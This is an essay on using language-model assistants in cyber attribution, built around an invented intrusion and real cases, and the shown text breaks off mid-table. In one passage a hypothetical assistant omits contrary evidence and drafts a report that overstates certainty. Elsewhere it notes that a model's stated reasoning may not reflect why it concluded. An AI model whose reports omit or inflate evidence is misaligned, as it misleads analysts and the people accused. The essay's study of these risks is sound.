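# Human-AI decision support for cyber attribution and the effect of analyst judgement

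## How investigators decide who carried out a cyberattack, and where language models enter

Cyber attribution is a reasoned judgement about which group, organisation or state carried out a cyber operation. Security firms make these judgements to tell customers what an intruder is likely to do next, and governments make them to justify sanctions, criminal charges and public accusations. Much of the work is slow reading, in which a specialist compares the traces of one intrusion with what others have written about earlier ones. Large language models can do a good deal of this reading. They can extract the technical facts from a report, suggest a culprit and write out the reasons. People in the field disagree about what role the models should have. Some want a model to advise while a person decides, some would let the model reach the conclusion, and some hold that neither a person nor a model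 should name an attacker from behaviour alone.

### An invented intrusion

Varnholt Ports, an invented company, runs container terminals that handle some military freight. One night in March, its security software detects a program on a file server reading the part of memory where Windows keeps passwords. The responder on duty disconnects the server from the network and works backwards through the logs. Eleven weeks earlier, someone logged in from outside with a real employee's password, moved from machine to machine using Windows' own administration tools, and began copying cargo manifests. On two servers the intruder left a loader, a small program that only fetches and starts other malware.

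Varnholt hires a threat-intelligence firm, which gives the case to an analyst, Mara Lind. The loader unscrambles its settings with an unusual routine that her firm has seen twice before, both times in intrusions it attributes to a group it calls Tin Lantern. Tin Lantern is an advanced persistent threat (APT) group, meaning a skilled and usually state-linked set of attackers, and most firms link it to the state of Ardenia. The loader received commands from a rented server whose IP address appears in another firm's report on a different group, Salt Ferry, which works for Ardenia's rival Torvia. The intruder issued nearly all commands between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in a time zone that Ardenia shares with its neighbours, including Torvia. One script contains a comment in Ardenian. The manifests would interest both Ardenia's armed forces and a gang that steals cargo. According to page 31 of an old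 incident report, somebody offered the loader's source code for sale on a criminal forum last year.

Lind considers three possible attackers: Tin Lantern, Salt Ferry, and criminals who bought the loader. Her firm tells Varnholt that Tin Lantern is likely responsible. Five months later, the national cyber agency, which holds an intercepted conversation it will not publish, names Ardenia's military intelligence service.

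### What each kind of evidence can show

The loader is Lind's strongest clue, because somebody had to write it, and people who write their own tools tend to keep using them. Some firms grade such evidence. Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how TrendAI, a business unit of the security firm Trend Micro, gives every item of evidence two marks: a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 6 for how credibly the information ties to the attacker. A custom loader starts at A2 and a single IP address at D4, and analysts do not adjust the marks from case to case. But attackers also use code that others wrote. *Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats*, by Saha, Mattei and colleagues, quotes a practitioner who knew of one company developing the malware that about ten Chinese groups used. The remark on page 31 raises the same problem in the Varnholt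 case, because if the source code was for sale, someone other than the loader's author may have used it.

A single IP address is weak evidence of who carried out an attack, because attackers rent servers, share them and break into other people's. A whole network of such machines can be much better evidence. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, describes how attackers tried to destroy equipment and data on 29 December 2025 at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant with almost half a million customers. CERT Polska found that the attackers had worked through hijacked servers and Cisco routers. It then used commercial records of network traffic to find more hijacked devices with almost identical characteristics. The communication between these devices largely matched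 earlier descriptions by Cisco and the FBI of the network used by a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra. The FBI associates that group with Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service.

The security firm ESET, whose software blocked the attackers' data-destroying program, or wiper, at one energy company, studied the wiper and attributed it to a different group, Sandworm. Sandworm is commonly identified with Unit 74455 of Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The attackers had spread the wiper through Group Policy, a Windows feature for managing many machines at once, as Sandworm typically does. The wiper also handled large and small files with separate routines, like an earlier one that ESET attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. CERT Polska also noticed similarities to Sandworm's tools but judged them too general to support an attribution. The script that spread the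 wiper used the same technique as older Sandworm scripts but shared no source code with them.

Both findings may be right. ESET attributed only the wiping, with medium confidence. It could not see how the attackers first got in, and it said another group might have gained access and handed it over, as it had seen happen in Ukraine earlier in 2025.

CERT Polska could not use the wiper from the manufacturing company to identify the attacker because the code had no distinctive features. A language model had probably written most of it, including comments that a human programmer was unlikely to have left. If more attackers let models write their tools, analysts will learn less from code and will have to rely more on other evidence.

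Investigators rely partly on the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs, because habits are harder to replace than servers. Analysts record them with codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker techniques and the groups reported to use them. The codes are coarse, and many groups share them. Many log in with stolen passwords, for example, and many now use Windows' own tools, as the intruder at Varnholt did. Unit 42, the threat-intelligence team of Palo Alto Networks, therefore examines particular commands and configurations before it treats a set of incidents as the work of one actor. But anyone can copy even these details once a security firm has published them.

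Language and timing are even easier to fake. An impostor could add the comment in Ardenian by typing one line. The working hours would be harder to fake, since somebody has to keep them up for eleven weeks, but Torvian agents and Ardenian criminals may work the same hours. The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, discusses the same problem with Russia and concludes that Moscow business hours, a Russian IP address and a Cyrillic keyboard are not enough for attribution, even together, because hackers in Russia share them with or without state support and outsiders can imitate them. Attackers have also used false flags, planting evidence or copying behaviour so that someone else takes the blame. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) describes GRU officers posing as North Korean and Chinese hackers when they attacked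 the 2018 Winter Games.

An analyst can infer a motive from the choice of victim, but several attackers may share that motive. In the Polish case, ESET treated the energy targets as evidence for Sandworm, while CERT Polska noted that they fitted Static Tundra. A fact that is equally likely under both hypotheses does not help an analyst choose between them.

Private analysts often can't get the evidence that would distinguish between possible attackers. Sometimes an attacker's online identities are enough. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* recounts how the journalist Brian Krebs followed one forum handle to a second nickname, in an investigation that led to an arrest in Canada, though it adds that criminals also steal, sell and plant such identities. More often, as the security firm DomainTools argues, linking behaviour to a named organisation takes warrants, intercepted communications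 (signals intelligence) or informants (human intelligence), and governments hold nearly all of these. Private analysts see some of this evidence when prosecutors publish an indictment, and they can match its details to the technical traces in their own files. Attackers cannot easily fake what an informant knows. For that reason, The Cipher Brief suggests, a false flag may be meant less to deceive intelligence services than to make the public doubt them.

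### Levels of attribution

"Who did it?" covers several questions, and an investigation can stop after any of them.

| Level | What it settles | At Varnholt |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted or generic | Whether someone chose this victim or sprayed an attack at thousands | Targeted: a person steered the intrusion for eleven weeks |
| TTPs | How the attacker behaves, and so what to search for next | Stolen login, Windows' own tools, a loader, theft of manifests |
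| Group | Which known set of attackers the activity belongs to | Tin Lantern, likely |
| State | Whom the group works for | Ardenia's military intelligence |

The lowest level of attribution sometimes takes a minute. One of the 15 practitioners whom Saha and colleagues interviewed checks an email gateway to see who else received a suspicious message. If a thousand other customers did, it probably wasn't aimed at anyone in particular. Linking activity to a group takes much longer. Unit 42 usually opens an "activity cluster" when it finds two or more related events, without knowing who is behind them. It generally watches a cluster for at least six months before attributing it to a single actor and giving that actor a temporary name. Before assigning a permanent name, it requires several pieces of evidence about each of the adversary, its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victims. These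 are the four parts of the Diamond Model, a standard scheme for organizing what is known about an intrusion.

Attributing a cyberattack to a state involves people who do no forensics. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, observes that attribution to an ultimately responsible party raises legal, policy and political questions as well as factual ones. In Poland, SecurityWeek reported, the CERT Polska team could describe the attackers' methods and point to a likely "threat actor", but had no authority to go further. Britain and EU member states later blamed FSB Centre 16, in the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. In the same announcement, the UK government accuses Russian services of tasking cybercriminals with collecting intelligence, so an analyst can identify the right group and still be wrong about who gave it orders.

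### Why the names do not match

Static Tundra has at least seven other names, including Berserk Bear, Dragonfly and Ghost Blizzard, according to The Hacker News (2026). The UK government gave nine names for the GRU's Unit 74455. Such names are mostly not exact synonyms, because each firm sees the intrusions against its own customers, groups them by its own rules and names each group. DomainTools calls these names placeholders that stand for a collection of evidence and a method of sorting it, and only indirectly for the attackers.

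Even one company can have two lists of attacker groups. Google's Mandiant and its Threat Analysis Group tracked attackers separately for years, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) started to merge their lists only in July 2026, when APT28, also known as FROZENLAKE, became LAKE RELIC. According to the announcement, direct comparison with other firms' groups is rarely possible because no two organisations see the same things. Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025) mentions a table of equivalent groups that Secureworks has kept public since 2020, but a row in such a table may match groups that only partly overlap.

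The address in the Salt Ferry report may be weaker evidence against attributing the intrusion to Tin Lantern than it looks, because the other firm may have filed under Salt Ferry some intrusions that Lind's firm would attribute to Tin Lantern. Stanczyk and Davis (2025), in *Our framework for comparative attribution in threat intelligence*, advise analysts at this point to write down what the other firm disclosed, what they are inferring about its sources, and what they would ask it if they could.

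### Likelihood and confidence

When Lind's firm writes that Tin Lantern is "likely" responsible, the word describes how probable the conclusion is, not how good the evidence for it is. An analyst can have excellent data and still put the chance at about even, or can think something 90% probable because of a single untested informant.

American intelligence agencies keep the two apart by rule. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees those agencies, ties likelihood to seven bands: "roughly even chance" means 45–55%, "likely" 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Confidence refers to the basis of the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the logic that joins them to the conclusion. Lind could state both like this:

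> Tin Lantern likely (55–80%) carried out the intrusion, but we have low confidence in this judgement because it rests mainly on a loader whose code may have been for sale.

British practice allows a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The UK government, for example, reported "high confidence" that Unit 74455 "almost certainly (95%+)" carried out the Olympic attacks and several others. An American agency would have to use two sentences, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence forbids combining them in one. According to National Intelligence University research, senior readers found the combination confusing.

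Security firms often state either a likelihood or a level of confidence, but not both. ESET's "medium confidence" that Sandworm was responsible could mean that ESET thinks this somewhat more likely than not, or that it thinks this very likely but has thin evidence. The ambiguity matters to anyone checking a firm's record, or a model's, because they can't test "medium" as they could test "80%", by counting how often such judgements turn out right.

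### Where a language model enters

Saha and colleagues interviewed practitioners between November 2023 and April 2024, and only two mentioned language models. One occasionally used an internal GPT model to summarise text. The other's team had tried Microsoft Copilot and seen some promise, but also meaningless and incorrect results. Models have improved a lot since then, and developers now build them into the whole process. For example, in the research system AURA, several model agents share the work of proposing a culprit and explaining the choice.

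Suppose Lind's firm gives her an assistant of this kind, and she first uses it to extract facts. She gives it the logs, the analysis of the loader and forty old reports, and it returns a table of techniques and indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as file hashes, domains and IP addresses. Automated extraction has long made one sort of mistake that is easy to spot. A practitioner told Saha and colleagues about feeds that take a Google address from a report and list Google as malicious. Lind would notice this and delete the line. An omission is harder to notice. If the assistant misses the remark on page 31, her table will include a custom loader with no sign that anyone ever sold it, and the hypothesis about criminals will begin to look far-fetched.

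Next she asks the assistant for similar cases. It can retrieve only what the firm has on file. Suppose that is thirty reports on Tin Lantern and two on Salt Ferry. The first page of results will probably all be about Tin Lantern, partly because the intruder resembles that group and partly because her colleagues have written so much about it. She can't tell from the screen how much each reason contributed.

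The analyst then sees a ranked list of suspects. Both its order and its omissions will influence her. A list of five known groups omits any group that nobody has named yet, as well as the possibility that two groups worked together, as may have happened in Poland.

She also asks the assistant to write the justification, which correctly lists the working hours, the Ardenian comment and the stolen manifests as consistent with Tin Lantern. But all three are also consistent with a Torvian false flag. A page of plausible reasons can make a case feel stronger without adding evidence, and the reasons a model writes may not be the ones that produced its ranking.

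Finally, the assistant drafts the report for Varnholt. Small changes in wording can make the attribution seem more certain than it is. "May have" can become "likely", or the line about low confidence can end up in an appendix. If the older reports use "Tin Lantern" and "Ardenia" interchangeably, the draft may do the same, and Varnholt's directors will read a judgement about a group as an accusation against a state.

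Lind reads the draft, corrects two errors and signs it. Under the firm's procedures, she is the decider and the assistant is a decision aid, a tool that supplies evidence, alternatives or a recommendation while a person makes the judgement. But her role is less clear if "decider" means whoever or whatever determines the conclusion that goes out, regardless of who signs it. Had she seen the remark on page 31, she might have written "roughly even chance". The assistant did not overrule her, but the draft left out the remark, so she never considered the question. To find the omission, she would have to read the forty reports herself, the task she had given the assistant.

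### Why correct answers are scarce

It is hard to measure whether such an assistant helps, because the truth about who carried out an attack is seldom available to compare with its answers. Few attackers confess or stand trial, and the intercepts that might settle a case stay secret. The "correct answers" in a test are therefore mostly earlier attributions, such as a vendor's report, a government statement or an entry in ATT&CK. A model that matches the label in 80 cases out of 100 has agreed with previous analysts 80 times, but usually nobody can tell how often those analysts were right.

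The Polish attack would make an awkward test item. The correct answer would be Sandworm if the test relied on ESET's analysis, but the FSB if it relied on the British statement, which gives no evidence for its choice. If the two groups shared the work, a test that accepts only one name would be wrong. Anyone who fixed the label in January also lacked facts that were published in August. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that month that attackers had also hit a smaller heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 residents. They had got in through a private mobile-data network, a route that CERT Polska had never seen used in a real attack.

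Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because they borrow from each other. Firms match their clusters of activity to government indictments, and governments cite firms, so three matching labels may come from one judgement whose basis outsiders cannot inspect. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that the states it examined only occasionally mentioned technical evidence, and gave levels of confidence or likelihood in a few instances.

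Some labels have better support. A detailed indictment can name officers and their unit, and an arrest can tie a handle to a person. But DomainTools points out that such evidence is firm only for the activity it covers, and that the link weakens as analysts apply it to later incidents. Varnholt will have the weaker kind of label. Once the agency has named Ardenia, databases will list the intrusion under Tin Lantern, and Lind's report will count as correct whether or not she saw page 31.

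## The case for tools that advise while analysts decide

On paper, Lind's firm already follows the rule, favoured by many American officials, that a tool may advise but a person makes the judgement. The ethics principles of the US Intelligence Community, the group of federal intelligence agencies, refer to "tempering technological guidance with the application of human judgment". Feedly's *Responsible AI Integration Guidelines for CTI Teams*, a template from a company that sells software to threat-intelligence teams, is blunter, making human analysts "the final arbiter of any analytic judgment" and giving them full responsibility for what they publish. Feedly wrote for people like Lind, but most others who defend the position write about intelligence analysis in general, so their arguments need some adapting to attribution.

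### The CIA's position

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency's analysts would get AI "coworkers". He said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would help them draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). He also said that people would keep making the important decisions (The Decoder, *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*). In June CIA Director Ratcliffe likewise said that "only people can decide which path to follow" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026).

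These are statements of principle. Ratcliffe's speech contains no rule about how much evidence an analyst must read before approving a draft, or about what happens when analyst and tool disagree. Insurance Journal's (2026) account of the speech also mentioned guidelines on AI tools that did not directly settle how much human involvement using the tools would require.

Drafting key judgements fits poorly with the other items on Ellis's list. Key judgements are the main conclusions of an intelligence report, and a busy reader may read nothing else. An analyst can still reject one that a tool has drafted, but she starts from the tool's answer instead of her own. The division of labour between tools and analysts also may not last. Ellis, who disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a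 decade.

### Someone must answer for the accusation

A wrong attribution can do a lot of harm. The British statement that blamed the FSB for the attack on Poland's energy plants also announced sanctions. A government that blamed the wrong state might retaliate against a country that had done nothing. The accused will want to know who reached the conclusion and on what grounds.

A minister cannot inspect the logs in person. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to officers who can do what they cannot do first-hand. This arrangement depends on the minister being able to ask those officers for their reasons.

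In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a senior intelligence analyst in the US government, argues that analysts who use generative AI must remain responsible for their assessments and accountable to decision-makers. McMahon's proposed rule would require these analysts to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

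An official who defends an accusation to a court, an ally or the accused state has to give reasons specific to the case, and a tool's good record on other cases is not such a reason. This duty to explain is a stronger argument for having the analyst reach the conclusion herself than the duty to take the blame. The head of an agency could take the blame by approving a tool, letting it name attackers, and resigning if it named the wrong one. If Lind can't explain why the loader points to Tin Lantern, her name on the report gives Varnholt someone to complain to but not the reasons for the attribution.

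Accountability does not guarantee good work either. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered 19 of its intelligence products retracted or substantially revised, even though analysts and managers had been accountable for them. A presidential advisory board had selected them from hundreds of reports written over the previous decade, and the agency said they fell short of its analytic standards and were not independent of political considerations.

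### Knowledge outside the files

Government analysts often hold secret material that a tool lacks, such as the intercept in the Varnholt case. They also know things that nobody has written down, such as which liaison officer exaggerates or which vendor tends to blame Torvia too readily.

SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from a joint project by an American and an Australian think tank, describes a future analyst who brings "tacit knowledge, common sense, and moral compass" to a tool's predictions. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* likewise leaves context, strategic judgement and ethical reasoning to people. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that generative AI works best with ample, reliable data, whereas the questions that merit an analyst's time come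 with incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory evidence.

The claim about secrets is the weaker part of this argument, because an agency can give a model access to secret material by installing it on a classified network. Ellis wants the CIA's AI coworkers inside the agency's own analytic platforms. In a private firm, the analyst may have no more secret material than the tool does, and Lind hadn't heard the intercept either.

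Unwritten knowledge is harder to transfer, though some of it will be recorded in the files as analysts explain their reasoning to their tools. SCSP itself expected future systems to take on more of the work and eventually to apply the analyst's craft directly to policymakers' questions. The case for human judgement will therefore need repeated revision if it rests on what models lack.

### Questioning a source

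Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, virtually all American intelligence on the country's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who was making it up. Intelligence agencies discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and policymakers did not hear about the signs of fabrication. IARPA, which funds advanced research for American intelligence, recounts the case in its announcement *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023).

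A false claim from an informant can read just like a true one, so someone has to ask how the informant could know and what he stands to gain. Lind can question her sources in the same way. She can phone the firm that filed the rented server under Salt Ferry and ask what else connected it to the group. She can also ask whoever wrote up an old incident what they left out. The answers may not be written down. An AI agent with an email account could send the same questions, but people at a competing firm will probably tell a trusted colleague more than they would tell a machine.

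Curveball is an uncomfortable example for people who want humans to make the decisions, because the people in that case could have pressed harder and didn't. The ability to question a source helps only if analysts habitually use it and have time to do so.

### Errors that repeat

Suppose three agencies investigate the Varnholt intrusion, and each has a one-in-ten chance of missing the remark about the loader's sale. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Now suppose all three leave the reading to the same tool, which also has a one-in-ten chance of missing the remark and gives all three the same result. The chance that they all miss it rises to one in ten, a hundred times higher, and their matching reports will look like confirmation.

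Pfaff (2026), a researcher at National Intelligence University, warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that generative AI may cause this kind of convergence by pushing analysts towards the most common interpretation. Pfaff recommends using several models alongside human judgement. No measurements support this argument yet. The true gap must be smaller than in the example, because analysts who read the same vendors' reports already share some errors. A single tool also has the advantage that developers who find a mistake can correct it for everyone.

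The argument against a shared tool that decides also applies to a shared tool that advises. If three analysts accept the same table of evidence and look no further, their agreement reflects only one reading of the files. Simply putting a person at the end of the process wouldn't fix this, but each agency could use a different model, or its analysts could read some of the reports themselves.

### Could a model's output meet Directive 203?

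American agencies already have analytic standards they could apply to a model's draft. After a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress passed a law that led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which contains these standards and the seven bands of likelihood. McMahon worked out what a tool would need to meet two of the directive's nine "tradecraft" standards, those on separating information from judgement and on analysing alternatives. McMahon thought tools might well meet them, but ran no experiment.

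The ODNI directive requires analysts to describe the quality of each source, including its age, access, motives and possible bias, and whether deception could be involved. A companion ODNI directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a citation wherever a judgement, an alternative or a level of confidence depends on a source. A model can attach a citation to every sentence, and Lind can open each one to check whether it supports the claim.

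McMahon also wants the tool to mark exact quotations and to separate facts from descriptions that interpret them. If a surveillance team saw a suspect drive through red lights and go the wrong way up a one-way street, the tool should report those actions, not just that the suspect drove "evasively". At Varnholt, it should give the hours of the commands and the time zone, because "Ardenian office hours" would include a conclusion.

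A model could do all this well and still fail Lind, because correct citations cover only what the draft includes. The directive also requires analysis to draw on all relevant information and products to acknowledge significant contrary evidence. Nobody can tell from the draft alone whether the tool left out page 31. Source quality is also hard to assess. If a vendor never disclosed how it linked a server to Salt Ferry, the model can only report that gap or guess.

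Disclosure rules help a little. ODNI has issued standards for citing AI-generated reports and generative systems, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* proposes also recording the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. But as McMahon points out, an analyst may not know that an AI tool has already shaped the material she received.

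A model can easily follow the directive's format for expressing uncertainty. It can state likelihood and confidence separately, and list the causes of uncertainty, the assumptions behind the judgement, and the developments that would change it. But a reader cannot tell from one report whether the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of such statements that turn out to be true. For example, the judgements it calls "likely" should prove right 55–80% of the time.

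Levels of confidence are even harder to check. According to the National Intelligence University study of confidence statements, the original 2007 directive did not define these levels, and analysts and agencies applied them inconsistently. A model trained on their reports would probably apply them inconsistently too.

Models may be best suited to helping analysts meet the requirement to identify and assess plausible rival hypotheses. Many analysts use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which they score each item of evidence against every hypothesis and drop the hypotheses that the evidence contradicts most. This takes a person a long time, and The Cipher Brief argues that AI makes it more feasible. A model could produce ten rival explanations for the Varnholt intrusion in a minute.

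Under McMahon's stricter condition, the tool must explain what weakness makes each alternative less persuasive. Lind's assistant might explain that criminals are unlikely culprits because nobody outside Tin Lantern has the loader. A reviewer would have no reason to object, since the reasoning would be clear and the alternative plausible, but the explanation would be wrong because the assistant had missed the advertisement on the forum.

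Directive 203 supports the advisory position less than one might expect, because most of its requirements concern the finished product, regardless of who wrote it. A model could therefore probably write a report that satisfied a reviewer who checked only the text. McMahon notes that the directive does not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis, and proposes the rule about independent judgement to fill that gap. ODNI now has a separate directive, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which The Cipher Brief says contains provisions meant to help, though it says the agencies still have work to do.

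### A tool that comments on the analyst's draft

IARPA's REASON programme, short for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online, aims to build a tool that only advises analysts. IARPA's *REASON* page compares the tool to a grammar checker that looks at evidence and reasoning instead of grammar. The software comments on an analyst's draft, either automatically or on request. IARPA does not intend it to write complete reports or replace analysts.

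With such a tool, Lind would read the material and write that Tin Lantern is likely responsible because the loader is its own work. The software would then search for relevant evidence she hadn't used, including evidence against her conclusion, and might point her to page 31. Next it would look for weak reasoning, which HSToday defines as reasoning that fails to support the judgement or contains logical flaws. If her draft cited the working hours, the software might comment that they fit Torvia equally well. Finally, it would help her work out which of the three explanations has the strongest support. Lind would decide which comments to accept.

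REASON differs from the analyst's current assistant mainly in the order of work. The current assistant produces its output before she has formed a view, so its omissions can shape what she concludes. REASON would test a view she already held. Of the tasks Ellis listed, comparing drafts with tradecraft standards resembles what REASON does, while having the software draft the key judgements reverses the order.

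A commenting tool can still mislead. An analyst who gets no comments may assume that she has missed nothing, just as writers tend to assume that a page without underlined words has no spelling mistakes. The tool also cannot point to evidence outside the files it searches.

IARPA planned nearly four years of development for REASON, with an independent team to test whether the systems helped analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports. *IARPA Army Issue BAA on Intelligence Analysis Report Program* (Cooper, 2023) reported that IARPA and the US Army Research Office opened the competition for research teams in March 2023. The programme manager, Steven Rieber, said REASON had "a very good chance of becoming a reality". IARPA's programme page gives no test results, so REASON is a good illustration of what a decision aid could do but not yet evidence of how much one helps.

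### When a signature is only a formality

The main objection to the advisory position is that analysts will approve whatever the tool produces. Pfaff expects that analysts who are short of time or have heavy workloads may accept AI-generated content uncritically. McMahon cites studies of office workers, including recruiters, in which some let an AI tool's judgement replace their own. Those studies come from other fields, but there is no obvious reason why attribution analysts would behave differently. If Lind approves every draft, her firm is in practice letting the tool decide, while still being able to blame her.

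Defenders of advisory tools can reply that this fault lies in how organisations arrange the review, and that organisations can fix it. An analyst's approval is meaningful only if she has time, access to the evidence and freedom to disagree.

Time is the easiest to take away. Suppose each of the forty reports takes half an hour to read, so that Lind needs twenty hours to check the assistant's table in full, but her manager allows two and a half. She could read five reports at random, but there is only a one in eight chance that they would include the one with page 31. She would do better to look for evidence that would overturn her conclusion. The case rests on a loader that only Tin Lantern is supposed to have, and searching all forty reports for any sign that someone else had it might take ten minutes.

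Managers may want to shorten even this sort of review. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* observes that an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for colleagues to coordinate, validate sources and approve the product. SCSP suggests that managers could probably make the review process somewhat more efficient. That may be right, but some of that time goes to the human judgement that the advisory position depends on. Edmondson warns in *Judgment Under Tempo* that systems which reward speed gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error.

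Access should include the material behind an assistant's output as well as a list of citations. Feedly's template requires analysts to engage with primary sources before they finalise an assessment, and to trace any attribution judgement to verified sources. Lind would need the forty reports, the prompts that produced the table, and the results that the assistant ranked too low to show. She may not be able to get all of this. Just Security argues that agencies cannot treat AI outputs as black boxes, but acknowledges that companies want to keep their algorithms secret.

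Government analysts have some formal protection when they disagree. Under Directive 203, agencies should tell readers about significant differences between their judgements. An analyst who thinks a report breaches the standards can complain within her own agency, then to an independent ombuds at ODNI if that fails or would not stay confidential. The ombuds handles complaints about bias, politicisation and poor tradecraft, so an analyst could presumably go there if a manager pressed her to accept a tool's conclusion. Lind has no ombuds, and she has a reason to defer to the assistant, because she can share the blame for a mistake if she followed its advice but not if she overruled it.

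An organisation can check whether its analysts are really reviewing the tool's drafts. Pfaff recommends audit logs and after-action reviews, and a log that kept both the tool's draft and the final version would show how often analysts change anything important. Few changes might only mean that the drafts are good. To test this, a manager could take a finished case, remove a piece of contrary evidence from the draft, and see whether an analyst with the original files notices. Attribution is hard to score because confirmed answers are scarce, but this test doesn't require knowing who carried out the attack. If analysts sign most of the altered drafts, the tool is effectively making the decisions.

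## The case for letting tools reach the conclusion

If analysts sign whatever a tool drafts, an agency can either try to get them to review the drafts properly or drop the review and let the tool's conclusion stand. Few people in intelligence argue openly for dropping the review, and some of the best arguments for it come from people who want humans to keep the final judgement. Most of the evidence comes from fields other than attribution.

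### More intrusions than anyone can read

Lind would need twenty hours to read the forty reports that bear on the Varnholt intrusion. If her firm took on fifty such cases a week, the reading alone would take 1,000 hours, or 25 full-time analysts. A firm without 25 spare analysts will leave most of those cases unattributed, so a model's conclusion would be the only one they get.

Intelligence agencies have the same problem on a larger scale. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, said that it held more data than any other US intelligence agency and needed help with it, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. At the National Security Agency, The Cipher Brief reports, software translates speech and identifies speakers in more than 90 languages, so that analysts can pick out the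 relevant few from millions of intercepted communications. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that American intelligence could become obsolete without radical change. The CIA's director, Ratcliffe, said the agency "can’t afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*), though he was talking about adopting AI, not about letting it decide.

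Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, expect models to go well beyond sorting. They describe a country with "CIA analysts in a data-center", where one system combines satellite images, phone-location traces, social media records and documents, and automates strategic analysis that people used to do. To test how close models are to this, they ran what they call a preliminary uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a tool adds to what people can do without it. The study concerns military and strategic intelligence in general, so even a large uplift would not show that a model can choose correctly between Tin Lantern and Salt Ferry.

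Speed is a better reason to let tools reach some conclusions than others. Varnholt needed to know quickly what the intruder was likely to do next, and a fast guess at which group was responsible would have helped. The national agency took five months to name Ardenia's military intelligence service, but naming it in an afternoon would not have made Varnholt's servers any safer.

### One standard for every case

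Analysts treat cases inconsistently because they get tired and start with beliefs about who usually attacks whom, and because some have managers who would prefer one culprit to another. People wrote the 19 products that the CIA withdrew or revised for falling short of its standards. A model could, in principle, give a custom loader the same weight every time. TrendAI already does something similar by hand when it sets the score for each type of evidence in advance.

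A model is also easier to test for bias than a person. Lind's manager could swap Ardenia and Torvia throughout the case file, along with the languages and the old reports on each group, and run the assistant again. The conclusion should swap too. If the assistant still names Ardenia, the manager has found a bias and can measure it by repeating the test on other cases. This test is harder to run on Lind, who would recognise the file the second time.

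But a model may not apply the same standard each time, even to a single case. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes an experiment that can test this. Agents built on four language models received the same data and hypothesis. Each agent chose its own methods and then declared the hypothesis supported or not. The researchers set the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, high enough to make the analyses more varied.

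Lind's firm could do the same with the Varnholt file. If 14 of 20 runs named Tin Lantern and six named the criminals, she would know not to trust any single run. Twenty matching runs would reassure her more than they should, because all of them might have missed page 31.

Because Martin describes intelligence as a delegation by decision-makers, this side can also argue that a minister could rely on a model in the same way as on an analyst. A minister who accepts Lind's conclusion can't see inside her head, and has to rely on her record and her stated reasons. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who are building an intelligence team around AI, has a good answer. Models can produce fluent reasoning, they write, but a model's account of its reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached its conclusion. People misreport their reasons too, so the difference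 is one of degree, and accountability is a stronger reason to keep a person in charge of an accusation.

### When an analyst makes the answer worse

Suppose an AI assistant names the right attacker in 80 cases out of 100, and an analyst overrules it in 20. The assistant was right in 12 of those 20 cases and wrong in the other eight, and the analyst finds the true attacker in six of those eight. That leaves 80 − 12 + 6 = 74 correct answers, six fewer than if the analyst had accepted all of the assistant's answers. Overruling a tool improves accuracy only if the analyst corrects more errors than she introduces, and a more accurate tool leaves fewer errors to correct.

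Nobody knows how well people, AI and the two together perform at attribution, but many experiments have compared them in other fields. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled the results of 420 papers on generative AI. In 2024 they pooled a largely different set of studies, most of them on older kinds of AI.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 also tested the AI alone |
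| Pair compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
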